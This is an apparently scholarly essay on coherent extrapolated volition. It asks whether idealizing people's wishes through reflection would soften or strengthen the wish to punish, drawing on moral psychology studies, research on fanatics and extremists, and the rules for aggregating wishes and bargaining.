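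Across all participants, Switch averaged 3.2 when they saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second, a shift from slightly good to slightly bad. Push moved much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. Among people who read these two versions, 45% rated them equally if they saw Push first, but only 24% did if they saw Switch first. Apparently many people who had condemned the push brought their view of the switch into line with it, while people who had approved of the switch did not extend their approval to the push, so the order influenced which judgement people adjusted.

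Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and had to wait fifteen seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order affected them just as much. It also affected philosophers no less when they claimed expertise on these problems or said they already had a stable opinion. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

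The evidence about principles is weaker, and principles matter most for the model. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect (roughly, that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them) after seeing the cases in one order, and 46% after seeing them in the other. In the 2015 study, 59% endorsed it with Switch first and 62% with Switch second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 66 philosophers in the later study were in conditions close to the original, too few to tell whether the first result was a fluke. But the cases philosophers read did affect their views on another principle. Of those who had read about the trapdoor, 32% said that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming them less personally, compared with 22% of those who had read about the push.

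*Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that order changes people's judgements only when they consider an act they would normally accept just after one they reject. The small shift in ratings of Push doesn't quite fit this, but the much larger shift in Switch does. If something similar happens with punishment, someone who has just condemned a violent robbery might judge a minor theft more harshly than usual, while someone who has just condemned a flogging might find ten years in prison harder to accept. People's wish to punish could then depend on whether they had been thinking about crimes or about penalties.

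A defender of CEV can say that a minute of reflection is very different from decades of it, and that an idealized person would notice the effect and reconsider the cases in the other order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman have some sympathy with this. Their results surprised them, and they are still inclined to think that enough expertise would protect people. But 77% of the philosophers said they were already familiar with the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect. If people are still this sensitive to the order of two paragraphs after years of thinking about a problem, an AI would have to check whether more years would remove the effect, rather than assume that they would.

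### Reflection in a computer

Philosophers have also built computer models of Rawls's reflective equilibrium. A 2021 model by Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun starts with a set of sentences, the logical relations between them, and a person's initial commitments, which are the sentences the person accepts at the start. The program looks for principles that account for those commitments and are systematic, which roughly means that a few principles cover a lot. It then revises the commitments to fit the principles better, without moving too far from the initial ones. It alternates between these two steps until neither changes anything.

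In 2023, Andreas Freivogel used a model of this kind to examine whether reflection leads people with different starting views to agree. In his simulations, reflection increased agreement but did not lead everyone to the same view. He concluded that reflection can justify several positions, but by no means all.

The sentences in these models are abstract and aren't about punishment, but the way the program scores positions suggests why Daniel's conflict might have two stable solutions. "Everyone who culpably does harm deserves to suffer" and "nobody deserves to suffer" are about equally systematic, so a preference for systematic principles doesn't favor either one. The result then depends on his starting commitments and how much weight he gives to staying faithful to them. An AI that gave this faithfulness a lot of weight would tend to preserve whatever he happened to feel when it began.

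### Is any order the right one?

If different orders lead to different wishes, an AI needs some reason to prefer one of them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (not the Carlsmith of the revenge experiments) examined the view that what is valuable for you depends on what an idealized version of you would value. He argues that there may be many such versions and that none has a special claim to be the real one. For example, what you end up caring about might depend on whether you read a certain novel before or after meeting a certain person.

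Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing among these versions. The first is to find a procedure that is best whatever you care about, such as giving you all the relevant information. But someone who knows everything still has to decide what to do when two of his values conflict. The second is to use the procedure you prefer now, but you may be torn about that too, and if your present preference is final, it can never be mistaken. The third is to ask your idealized self which procedure is best, but that is circular, because you first have to know which idealized self to ask. A bad procedure can also win your approval afterwards, since someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would probably describe the brainwashing as enlightenment.

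The Daniel at 10 is glad he settled his principles before a sad story could sway him, while the Daniel at 0 is glad he heard the story before committing to a theory. Each can explain what he thinks the other got wrong, but neither explanation would persuade the other.

Asking today's Daniel which order to use may not help either, because the law has precedents for both and he might well approve of each. Legislatures set the range of penalties for a crime before anyone knows who will commit it, partly so that sympathy or disgust for a particular offender doesn't influence the range. Judges often hear about an offender's upbringing before choosing a sentence within that range.

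The best case for putting information first comes from the reason for idealizing people at all. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, argues that we should look to informed desires because they respond to what the options are really like. He was writing about what is good for a person, but a similar argument applies to punishment. If Daniel's principle responds to a largely false picture of criminals, it doesn't respond to what criminals are really like, so he should correct the picture before drawing conclusions from the principle.

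This is a fairly strong argument for giving Daniel accurate beliefs, but information in the model also halves his wish to punish. A retributivist could say that the facts about the swindler's childhood are true but irrelevant, and that Daniel's softening is a lapse caused by pity. Sobel compares idealization to a careful ice cream test, in which the organizers vary the order of the flavours in case a lingering taste of toothpaste spoils the first one. Everyone agrees that toothpaste spoils the test, but people disagree about whether the swindler's childhood or Daniel's fury spoils his judgement.

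Sobel was answering David Enoch, who had compared idealizing a person to improving a watch. We have reason to charge a watch's battery because there is a correct time, which the watch might otherwise get wrong. If there is likewise a truth about what wrongdoers deserve, independent of what Daniel would conclude, the right order is the one more likely to lead him to it. If the truth depends only on what he would conclude, neither order can be more reliable, because there is nothing else to check his conclusions against.

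Some people hope to avoid the problem because they expect all careful reflection to converge. Yudkowsky supports this hope by arguing that people often disagree because they have guessed differently about facts or reasoned badly, and that knowledge and better thinking should reduce both kinds of disagreement. But William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in 2025 that we shouldn't expect most people to reach the correct moral view and also be motivated to act on it. Present agreement about punishment is a particularly poor guide to whether people would agree after reflection, since it may depend on the fact that prisoners eventually die.

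There is also an argument for trusting reflection without knowing whether it converges, but it works only for people who have no firm views yet. If reflection converges, they gain by following it, and if it doesn't, no end point is better than any other, so they lose nothing. A woman who is already sure that nobody deserves endless suffering could lose something she cares about if she left the question to a process that might take her to 10.

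### Acting only where the orders agree

The obvious remedy is to extrapolate each person in many orders and act only on wishes that appear in all of them. An AI could do this by starting each prediction from the same mind, whereas a human experimenter could not restore Daniel's earlier mind once he had turned his anger into a principle. In the model, someone at 4 gives up the wish in either order, and someone at 6 has no settled wish.

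Four improvements can be made in 24 orders, which is a manageable number. But "knew more" covers many facts, and even ten books can be read in more than 3.6 million orders. The AI would have to sample the possible orders and decide how much agreement among the results is enough. If it required unanimity, a single strange order could block any conclusion, such as one in which Daniel spends his first ten years of reflection reading only about torture. If it excluded strange orders, it would need a standard for what is strange, which would raise Carlsmith's problem again. Requiring agreement in 95% of the sampled orders might be a sensible compromise, though the result would depend on which orders the AI was likely to sample.

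Yudkowsky warned against an AI that keeps trying procedures until one produces a coherent answer, a search that is more likely to succeed the longer it continues. His warning doesn't count against requiring many orders of the steps to agree, because that requirement makes an answer harder to find.

It is less clear what the AI should do about a prisoner when different orders give different results. Suppose one order leads Fred to want Steve imprisoned for five years, another for forty years, and a third for life. All three sentences include the first five years. After that, the AI can't leave the question open, because Steve will be either in prison or out of it. Releasing him keeps more options available, since the AI could imprison him again later but couldn't give him back the years. A retributivist might object that this makes leniency the default without any argument that leniency is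 right. That is true, but punishing Steve too much would be much harder to undo than punishing him too little, and even a retributivist thinks it wrong to punish people more than they deserve.

The remedy does nothing about people whose wish to punish is already very strong. In the model, the person who starts at 10 ends at 10 in both orders, and so passes the test, as does the person who starts at 4. Agreement between the orders shows that the order made no difference, but this can happen because the starting point alone determined the result.

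The AI would therefore have to vary the starting point as well. Suppose the wish to punish of a murdered girl's father is at 10 on the day of the verdict and at 7 a year later. If the AI started from his state of mind on the day of the verdict, every order of the steps would lead to a principle of the greatest strength. If it started from his state of mind a year later, the same two steps would take him to 0 in one order and to 10 in the other.

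## Does extrapolation mainly make fanatics more competent?

A fanatic's wish to punish is already near its strongest, so the order of the steps in extrapolation makes little difference. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines a fanatic as someone who combines complete certainty with hatred of an enemy group and a readiness to use any means against it. Fanatics often want severe punishment for a great many people, but their bad plans can protect their enemies. The Islamic State, for example, wasted resources on holding Dabiq, a town of no strategic importance, because a prophecy placed the final battle there. If extrapolation corrected such errors but left the hatred intact, it would make fanatics more dangerous.

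### Three people who want the same camps

Suppose a famine has killed a tenth of a country's people. A movement blames the grain merchants and wants to put every merchant family in labour camps for life. Petr, Lena and Josef belong to the movement and support the camps.

Petr's support depends on a factual belief. He thinks the merchants hid grain to drive up prices, and that anyone who did that while children starved deserves a life of hard labour. Lena's support comes from her values. She has hated merchants since she was a girl, and the famine only gave her a respectable reason. Josef shares Petr's belief, but he also has a rule about what may change his mind. The movement's founder wrote that the merchants are guilty, and Josef thinks a loyal person doesn't reopen a question the founder has settled.

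Suppose the extrapolation supplies the true harvest records. They show that a fungus destroyed the crop, and that only 40 of the country's 9,000 merchants hid any grain. Petr no longer wants to punish the other 8,960, or anybody's children. He may still want to punish the 40 just as severely, because the records contain no evidence about what a hoarder deserves.

Lena stops mentioning the famine, but she wants the camps as much as before. She has also learned where the merchants' relatives live and how long prisoners survive on a given ration. Her wish to be a better person might remove her hatred if she is ashamed of it, as it did for the version of Fred who hoped to stop hating, but it could strengthen her hatred if she is proud of it.

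Josef is harder to predict. If the AI added the harvest records to its model of him, he would probably conclude that the merchants had forged them. The AI could then add more facts, including the founder's diary, in which he admits making the story up. If Josef was loyal because he thought the founder told the truth, he would end up agreeing with Petr. But he may think that loyalty means believing the founder whatever the evidence. In that case he would want the AI to ignore any version of him that had read the diary. CEV gives him some grounds for asking, because it is supposed to extrapolate people "as we wish that extrapolated." If the AI agreed, he would have blocked the procedure at its first step.

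Yudkowsky has a partial answer. He imagines a Fred who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B and refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet would be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition muddled. Josef's is muddled too if he would be horrified, years later, to learn that he had imprisoned innocent families. But it is hard to say what discovery would bewilder Josef the way the empty box would bewilder Fred. If another famine came after the camps had killed every merchant in the country, he could blame the merchants who had fled abroad. If nothing would ever bewilder Josef, his volition isn't muddled, and his refusal to learn is a fairly clear wish.

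Real fanatics presumably mix these motives, and it is hard to tell from the outside which one matters most. Petr, Lena and Josef would all say they want the camps because the merchants starved children.

### Do fanatics want to know the truth?

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that many fanatics are like Josef. They often seem to want, above all, to have their existing beliefs vindicated, and when the world contradicts those beliefs, they try to change the world. The essay's example is Yigal Amir, who assassinated the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, apparently in part to make predictions in the Torah come true. Such people may reject the idea that knowing more should change what they believe. They may also wish they were more devout and zealous, so extrapolating their ideals would not deradicalize them.

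The essay then imagines the leader of a theocracy who gets control of a superintelligent AI in 2040. He has overseen the torture and execution of thousands. To change his mind, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities and that his enemies were largely right. The essay asks whether an AI that cared about his interests would spare him this misery and reshape the world to fit his beliefs instead.

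This example is less convincing than the general argument, because it doesn't separate what the leader wants to hear from what he would want done if he knew the truth. A woman who leaves a letter from the hospital unopened doesn't want to read that she has cancer, but she may well want treatment if she has it. An AI that extrapolates the leader's wishes only has to predict what he would conclude, and could act on that without making him discover the truth himself. So although he has avoided evidence all his life, we can't infer much from that about what he would want if he had it. His wish to be more zealous is a bigger problem, since CEV has to take his ideals from him.

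Some fanatics reason at length. Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, sent out a manifesto of more than 1,500 pages. In *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Fanaticism*, Katsafanas says that fanatics may consider objections at length but never let the outcome decide whether they keep their basic commitment. He calls such a commitment dialectically invulnerable, meaning that no argument could dislodge it. He thinks that fanatics need this protection because their sense of who they are depends on the commitment, and that they feel threatened whenever other people don't share it.

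If Katsafanas is right, giving Josef more time to think might only lead him to defend his views at greater length. But Katsafanas's account also suggests a way for Josef to soften. If certainty protects a fragile identity, then a Josef who had grown up with secure friendships and work he was proud of might not need it, and ordinary arguments could persuade him. The AI would have to decide whether that counts as an improvement by Josef's standards, since he might see the more secure version of himself as weak.

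A little evidence suggests that rules against doubt matter as well as cruelty. In the survey in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, people who wanted hell created were more likely to think that some people, texts or traditions are always correct and should never be doubted (a correlation of 0.32), and they also tended to be more sadistic (0.25). Both correlations are modest, and the difference between them is probably too small to mean much. The essay also cites the World Values Survey, in which 30% of Americans said they would keep their religious beliefs if science conflicted with them. Hardly any of these people are fanatics, and many may just distrust scientists, which is compatible with wanting to be right.

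The essay acknowledges in its notes that most people's idealized preferences might well give priority to the truth. It also suggests that some fanatics could be persuaded to accept an unbiased process of learning by telling them that, if they are right, more knowledge can only vindicate them. This could work on Josef, since refusing would look like doubt, but he would be agreeing because he expected to be proved right. If the AI let him withdraw once the founder's diary turned up, he could veto anything he didn't like. If it held him to his agreement, it would be relying on consent he gave only because he misjudged the result.

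### The al-Qaeda programmers

Yudkowsky used a similar idea in 2004 to argue that even terrorists might choose a procedure that could correct them. People sometimes asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. His first answer was that they would get it wrong, and the AI would cover the solar system in tiny copies of the Qur'an. He then imagined programmers who were skilled enough to succeed but still had al-Qaeda's morals, and would reduce Israel and the United States to ash. These programmers had studied evolutionary psychology and decision theory, knew that they weren't wise, and were afraid of ruining the future of Islam through a mistake they couldn't see.

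One of these programmers asks what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence, and proposes that they follow the same advice themselves. Another suggests telling him to implement the Qur'an, but he would never agree to that. They need advice that could rescue him from fundamental errors he doesn't know he is making, and they could persuade him to take it by pointing out that he would want them to take it too. Yudkowsky thinks they would advise him to extrapolate his wishes and to include the whole world, because they couldn't expect him to include only Muslims. They would hope that everyone, once extrapolated, would accept Islam, and if they were wrong, the procedure would correct them.

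This is a good argument, because the programmers only have to fear their own mistakes enough to accept the procedure, and don't have to become kinder first. But people with that fear are probably no longer fanatics. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* includes certainty in its definition of fanaticism, and uses the phrase "Bayesian Nazi" for someone who has a fanatic's other traits but could still change his mind.

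Much depends on which mistakes the programmers fear. A devout man may be terrified of misreading scripture without doubting that scripture is true. He would consult more religious scholars but see no reason to consult atheists. Yudkowsky's programmers go further because they accept that their own errors might feel the same from the inside as the atheist's do. But a man who thinks God has spoken only to his side could give the atheist one piece of advice and follow another himself.

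The essay's notes add that Yudkowsky's argument relies on a selection effect. He assumes that only unusually careful people could solve the technical problems, but a fanatical group might steal or adapt someone else's solution. Fanatical regimes have also developed rockets and nuclear weapons without becoming humbler about their doctrines. This objection seems right, and it limits Yudkowsky's argument to groups that do the difficult work themselves.

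Yudkowsky seems to have doubted how long the programmers' caution would last. He considers a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome once and could only approve it or stop it. If the programmers needed a Last Judge, he would advise them to set up many safeguards, because he doesn't want them to discover that everyone will end up an atheist and be tempted to meddle. They might accept correction in general but refuse a particular correction once they saw it.

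### Hare's fanatic

More facts won't change Lena's mind, since her hatred doesn't depend on any. Philosophers have long argued about whether someone like her is making a mistake. The British philosopher R. M. Hare thought moral judgements were prescriptions that had to apply to everybody in the same situation. If Lena says merchants ought to go to the camps, she must accept that she ought to go too if she were a merchant. Most people would then give up the judgement. But *Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism* (2008) points out that a Nazi could be so committed that he would prescribe his own extermination if he turned out to be Jewish.

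In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare called such a person a fanatic, in a narrower sense than the essay's. Hare's fanatic puts an ideal above everybody's interests, including his own. Hare admitted that his argument failed against anyone who sincerely kept to such an ideal, but he thought very few people would. Retributivists can keep to theirs more easily than the Nazi can. Michael Moore, for example, already applies his principle to himself, so the test gives him no reason to be more lenient towards others.

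In *Fanático moral*, Oliveira discusses this reply alongside a later one from Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981). Hare argued there that if I fully understand what it is like for you to suffer, I must want, as strongly as you do, not to suffer like that if I were in your place. Lena would therefore have to weigh her wish for the camps against preferences as strong as those of all her victims combined. Suppose her wish has a strength of 100, and each of 9,000 merchants has a wish of strength 10 to stay out of the camps. She would have to weigh 100 against 90,000, and would give up her wish. She could keep it only if there were fewer than ten merchants, or if it were more than 900 times as strong. Hare thought it very unlikely that any real person's hatred was that strong.

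If this argument works, extrapolation should soften almost every fanatic who can think clearly. Hare also described an ideal moral thinker, the archangel, with superhuman powers of thought and no partiality to itself. According to *Good and Gold*, a history of metaethics, he claimed archangels would never disagree in their moral judgements. Archangels resemble the idealized people whose wishes CEV would predict, but Hare made them impartial by definition. CEV would make Lena impartial only if she wanted to be or would become so by learning and thinking.

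The weakest step in Hare's argument is the one from understanding suffering to wanting to prevent it. A torturer may understand pain very well and use that understanding to choose his methods. Hare could reply that the torturer doesn't fully understand it. But if full understanding has to include wanting the pain to stop, it is more than knowledge, and giving Lena more knowledge might not produce it. A retributivist could also accept that he would desperately want to escape punishment if he were the murderer, but deny that this desire affects what the murderer deserves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* says that posterity is unlikely to "ratify the logical validity" of Hare's theory.

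Hare's argument is even less likely to persuade Josef, because it works only on people who follow it through. Katsafanas notes that in *Moral Thinking* Hare also described fanaticism as a "refusal or inability to think critically."

### A coherent Caligula

Allan Gibbard (1999) described a more extreme version of Lena. His Caligula, unlike the Roman emperor, is perfectly coherent. He wants only to make other people suffer as much as possible, and he has no false beliefs or conflicting aims for extrapolation to correct.

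The view that a person's reasons depend entirely on what that person cares about seems to imply that Caligula has good reason to torture people. Sharon Street accepts this implication in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She argues that "ideally coherent eccentrics" like Caligula seem obviously mistaken mainly because we imagine them as ordinary humans with one strange desire. When we imagine them in detail, they are so alien that it is much less obvious that they have overlooked a reason. On her view, the rest of us can still have excellent reasons to stop Caligula.

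Street's defence gives little reason to hope that clear thinking rules out cruelty. But it suggests that we shouldn't expect to meet a coherent Caligula. Lena may love a son whose best friend is a merchant's child, and may like to think of herself as fair. These values conflict with her hatred, so making her values consistent could weaken it. But if she decided that her son's friendship was a disgrace, consistency could strengthen her hatred, as it could Daniel's fury at the swindler.

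Most fanatics also say their enemies are guilty, whereas Caligula doesn't care what his victims have done. If a fanatic sincerely cares about guilt, evidence of innocence should matter to him. An AI could check this by predicting what he would want if he were certain that his enemies were innocent. Petr would then drop the camps, but Lena wouldn't.

### Education and violence

Education gives people more knowledge and more practice in thinking. Many violent movements contain quite a lot of educated people, though we might expect few if knowledge and practice reliably softened fanatics. Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková (2003) looked at 129 Hezbollah fighters who had died in action. About 47% had at least attended secondary school, compared with 38% of Lebanese people of similar age.

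Efraim Benmelech and Claude Berrebi (2007) studied Palestinian suicide bombers and found that organizations assigned the older and better-educated ones to more important targets. These bombers were less likely to fail and tended to kill more people when they attacked. This is fairly direct evidence that education can make violent people more competent without making them less violent. But the study doesn't rule out that education makes people in general less violent, because anyone it had put off violence would not have volunteered, and the organizations probably chose the ablest of those who did.

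The best-known work on this subject is *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), by Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog, who collected biographies of several hundred violent Islamists. Of those who had been to university and whose field of study could be identified, about 45% had studied engineering, several times the expected share. Engineers were also unusually common on the violent far right but rare on the violent far left, where students of the humanities and social sciences were more common.

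Gambetta and Hertog suggest that many engineers in the Muslim world became radical because they couldn't find jobs that matched their qualifications. They also suggest that people who want order and clear answers are drawn both to engineering and to movements that promise them. If so, engineering courses didn't create the fanaticism, though they apparently didn't cure it either. Teaching people about society instead of machines wouldn't be enough to cure it, since many left-wing terrorists had read plenty of social theory.

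Studies of people who leave violent groups are more useful, because they follow changes within one person. John Horgan interviewed 29 former members of such groups for *Walking Away from Terrorism* (2009). Nearly all had stopped taking part in violence, but he thought most still held radical views. Altier, Boyle and Horgan (2017) analysed 87 autobiographies by people who had been involved in terrorism, and found that disappointment with the group's strategy, leaders or daily life played a large part in leaving more often than a change of ideology did.

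Someone who leaves an extremist group because its bombings aren't achieving anything has learned that its methods don't work. An extrapolated Lena would learn this too, but she might also realize that a very powerful AI could succeed where the bombs had failed. She would then no longer have the reason that made many real extremists stop.

Some extremists do change their beliefs. Sayyid Imam al-Sharif, an Egyptian whose books had influenced al-Qaeda, published a long rejection of much of its violence from prison in 2007. He argued on Islamic grounds, which shows how someone like Josef might change without breaking his own rule, for instance by discovering that the founder had forbidden anyone to punish children. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second-in-command, suggested that the Egyptian authorities had pressured al-Sharif, and it is hard to know how freely he wrote.

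Pete Simi and colleagues (2017) interviewed 89 former white supremacists in the United States. Many had rejected the ideology but still had sudden, unwanted feelings of hatred, which some compared to an addiction. For them, becoming "more the people we wished we were" would mean losing the hatred, as Yudkowsky hoped. But an AI that had extrapolated the same people ten years earlier would have started from ideals that made the hatred a source of pride. It would have had to predict that they would abandon those ideals, and then decide whether to count the change as growth or, as they would have seen it at the time, as betrayal.

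### When better thinking changes the aim

A person can get better at pursuing an aim without gaining a reason to question it. The man in Yudkowsky's example still wants his banana after he finds a simpler way to reach it. If Lena learned that the camps would be too expensive, she would look for cheaper ones.

Competence does weaken an aim that is only a means to something else. Members who wanted the camps only to prevent another famine would want better seed instead once they understood the fungus. A person may also lose interest in an aim that turns out to be impossible. Suppose Lena wants the merchants to admit, sincerely and with full knowledge of the facts, that they starved the country. Most of them didn't, so she can't get that from them. She might settle for false confessions, or find she doesn't want those.

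Good habits of thought can also spread from one subject to another. An engineer who checks every measurement twice may start to check what the movement's founder wrote. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes how fanatical regimes try to prevent this by allowing open-minded thinking only where they need it, such as in weapons research. They don't always manage to keep ideology out of that research. According to the essay, the Nazi nuclear programme failed partly because the Nazis rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics."

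A regime can keep its scientists and its ideologues apart, and a busy person can avoid thinking about how two of his beliefs fit together. An idealized person would have much more time to notice the conflict. This is probably the best reason to expect extrapolation to do more than improve fanatics' plans. It applies to Petr, and to Josef if he thinks the founder told the truth. It doesn't apply to Lena's hatred, because that doesn't conflict with any fact about merchants.

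If a superintelligent AI were already doing the planning, making Lena a better planner would add little to the danger. She would mainly contribute the aim, and extrapolation could make that more precise. She may never have considered whether "the merchants" includes their clerks, their sons-in-law, or people who sold grain for one summer. An extrapolated Lena would have an answer for each of them, and she could include more people than she has in mind now.

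An AI also couldn't assume that extrapolation had failed just because a fanatic remained certain. Katsafanas counts the American abolitionist John Brown as a fanatic with a just cause. In 1856 Brown and his sons dragged five supporters of slavery from their homes and hacked them to death. In 1859 he raided the federal armory at Harpers Ferry, hoping to start an uprising that would free the slaves. If he had known more, he would have foreseen that the raid would fail, and he might have regretted the killings. But he would still have been certain that slavery was a great evil, and a procedure that made him doubt it would have made him worse.

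## Would stronger wishes to punish survive being combined with everyone else's?

CEV would act only on wishes that people share, which Yudkowsky hoped would filter out much cruelty. Lena may come to want the labour camps even more, but the merchants would be in danger only if enough other people agreed with her or too few objected.

### How many people would create hell?

The survey in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* is the best evidence about how many people start out with an extreme wish to punish. In it, 11–14% of participants in some countries and 19–25% in others wanted to create an eternal hell for at least 1% of humanity. The researchers questioned 3,082 adults but analysed the answers of only 1,084. They excluded people who failed an attention check, gave no plausible age, did not report answering with complete honesty, or gave badly inconsistent answers, such as that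 70% of humanity deserve extremely happy lives and 60% deserve unbearable pain forever.

Besides the statement about hell, participants rated two others on a seven-point scale. One was that the world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever, and the other was that they would personally create such a system.

When either of these replaced the statement about hell, the results were slightly lower, at 7–11% in the United States, Britain and Pakistan and 16–24% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. When asked only what proportion of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, more than half of all participants said at least 1%, and a quarter said at least 7%.

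Many of these people probably didn't mean their answers. They were online workers with a reason to hurry, and the researchers suspect that many read the question about hell as asking whether they approve or disapprove of evil people. The samples weren't representative, and translation may have changed the meaning of some questions. Pakistan's sample was the weakest, since only 13% of participants there met the researchers' conditions. Of those, 51% agreed with creating hell, but only 25% also chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer, and 10.5% also thought that at least 1% of humanity deserves it. A stricter selection of 748 participants from all six countries gave similar but slightly less retributive results.

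Even the sincere answers describe what people think now, after a few seconds, while CEV would be based on what they'd think after decades of reflection. About half the Pakistani participants who would create an eternal hell didn't choose "Forever" on the question about duration, so their answers were inconsistent. Like Daniel with his two swindlers, they could become consistent in either direction, by deciding against an eternal hell or by accepting that the punishment should last forever. Reflection could therefore lower or raise the 10.5%.

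People who wanted to create hell were somewhat more sadistic and more hostile to doubt. They were also more likely to think that society should always follow their core principles, whether or not other people agree (correlation 0.37). If that view survives extrapolation, some of the people who want the harshest punishments will also be the least willing to compromise.

### How much would each wish count?

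Under the rules Yudkowsky set out in 2004, the AI gives a wish more weight as more people share it, and as they hold it with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. The wish loses weight as people disagree with it, but muddled disagreement counts for less. He says a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference among 60%.

He also wanted to require less agreement for keeping humanity out of a narrow range of futures than for steering humanity into one, and to give more weight to a "no" from our distant future selves than to a "yes". In his example, there is an 80% chance that those selves will attach huge value to cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. That may be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecake we have.

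Under these rules, Daniel's wish to punish would count for more if he turned his anger into a principle, because a principle is less muddled than a grudge. This would be true even if he felt the wish no more strongly and nobody else had come to share it.

The formula and numbers in this example are made up. Suppose the weight of a wish is the share of people who hold it, times how strongly they hold it, times how clear it is on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose also that 12% of people want endless punishment for the worst criminals and everyone else mildly opposes it.

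| | Share | Strength | Clarity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For endless punishment, before reflection | 0.12 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.096 |
| For endless punishment, after reflection | 0.12 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.768 |
| Against endless punishment | 0.88 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.44 |

At first the wish for endless punishment loses easily. Reflection then doubles its strength and makes it four times as clear, so it overtakes the opposition even though nobody has changed sides. If the AI triples the weight of opposition, because blocking a wish should be easier than enacting it, the opposition weighs 1.32 and wins again. On these numbers, the tripling would no longer be enough if the minority who want endless punishment grew to more than about 19% of humanity.

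The example is unfair to the majority because only the minority reflects. If the majority also thought about endless punishment for fifty years, many of them would presumably come to oppose it more strongly and clearly. At a strength of 2 and a clarity of 0.8, they would weigh about 1.41 and win without any tripling. The danger is greatest if their opposition stays vague, perhaps because they partly believe that the worst criminals deserve endless punishment.

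The people facing punishment would object most strongly. If they made up 1% of humanity, with a strength of 100 and perfect clarity, their opposition alone would weigh 1, more than the minority's 0.768. But an AI might cap strength at 10 so that nobody could dominate by caring enormously. Their opposition would then weigh only 0.1, so a cap meant to limit fanatics' influence could limit their victims' influence more.

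Yudkowsky changed his mind about these rules almost at once. He worried that if every change required a compromise, people would find it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. He thought a strong enough win might need the power to rewrite the whole procedure. So he reclassified the rules as suggestions for a good world to live in, which the initial procedure might not include. This makes mistakes easier to correct, but the rule that favours blocking could be missing when humanity's extrapolated wishes determine what replaces CEV.

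### When hatreds cancel out

Yudkowsky had another reason to expect kindness to outweigh hatred when everyone's wishes are combined. He thought the wishes of groups that hate each other, such as Israelis and Palestinians or Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, would cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, would add up like the photons in a laser.

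Hatred of a particular group does seem to cancel out when people's wishes are combined, but a principle of desert doesn't name a group. A Catholic and a Protestant who would each like to see the other side suffer could both conclude that anyone who murders a child deserves to suffer forever, and those wishes add up just as Gandhi's and King's do. A grudge that develops into a principle therefore loses the specific target that made it cancel out.

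They may still disagree about who is guilty. If one thinks a bomber was a murderer and the other thinks he was a soldier, they agree only about punishing the people they both consider guilty. Learning more would settle some of these disagreements, and could increase or reduce the number of people they both consider guilty.

### Voting other people into hell

Yudkowsky considers a case where only 20% of people turn out to be nice. He says "ordinary selfishness" would still stop the rest from voting themselves into everlasting hell. But he calls it a real possibility that they would pass a rule that harms none of the voters but lets anyone with computing power use it however they like, including to create innocent beings and torture them.

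Selfishness gives people a reason to oppose only the punishments they expect to undergo themselves. Extrapolated voters would probably know whether they would be punished. If a proposal condemned 1% of humanity, the other 99% would have no selfish reason to oppose it, however severe the punishment. Selfishness would defeat a proposal to condemn 60% of humanity, so it limits how many people are punished much better than it limits how severely or for how long.

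Affection might protect more people than selfishness does. If each condemned person had twenty close friends and relatives, up to a fifth of humanity would have someone to lose, and most of them would object strongly. They might stop objecting if they came to see their partiality as a fault, as a judge might if his brother were on trial before him. Some of the guilty might vote for their own punishment, as Michael Moore hopes he would.

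An AI that combined everyone's wishes would not count those of the dead. A powerful AI might still be able to copy a dead tyrant and punish the copy. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* recounts that the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a fantasy of keeping Hitler alive in unending agony. Sapolsky is adamant that he would never want to act on the fantasy, so his extrapolated wishes would presumably leave it out. Someone proud of the same fantasy would want the AI to include it.

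An AI could also produce hells without anyone voting for them. The essay's notes quote William MacAskill's 2018 suggestion to divide the universe equally among ten billion people, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and then let them trade. Unless a rule forbade it, anyone who wanted a hell could build one in their own galaxies. MacAskill now seems more pessimistic about such schemes.

### Bargaining with people who want to hurt you

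A later version of CEV combines people's wishes through bargaining instead of a formula. As *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* describes it, delegates representing billions of extrapolated people would negotiate and vote on what the AI does. The idea comes from a 2009 blog post by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Thomas Cederborg, who studies what goals a powerful AI should have, argues that this version gives a lot of extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake.

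Delegates who want to punish get their influence from what happens if the talks fail. In Bostrom's proposal, a randomly chosen delegate would then become dictator. Suppose 1% of people want everyone else to suffer forever. The other 99% value a good future at 1, an empty one at 0 and eternal torment at −100. If the talks fail, they have a 99% chance of a good future and a 1% chance of torment, which is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 to them. They would therefore rather accept an empty future than let the talks fail.

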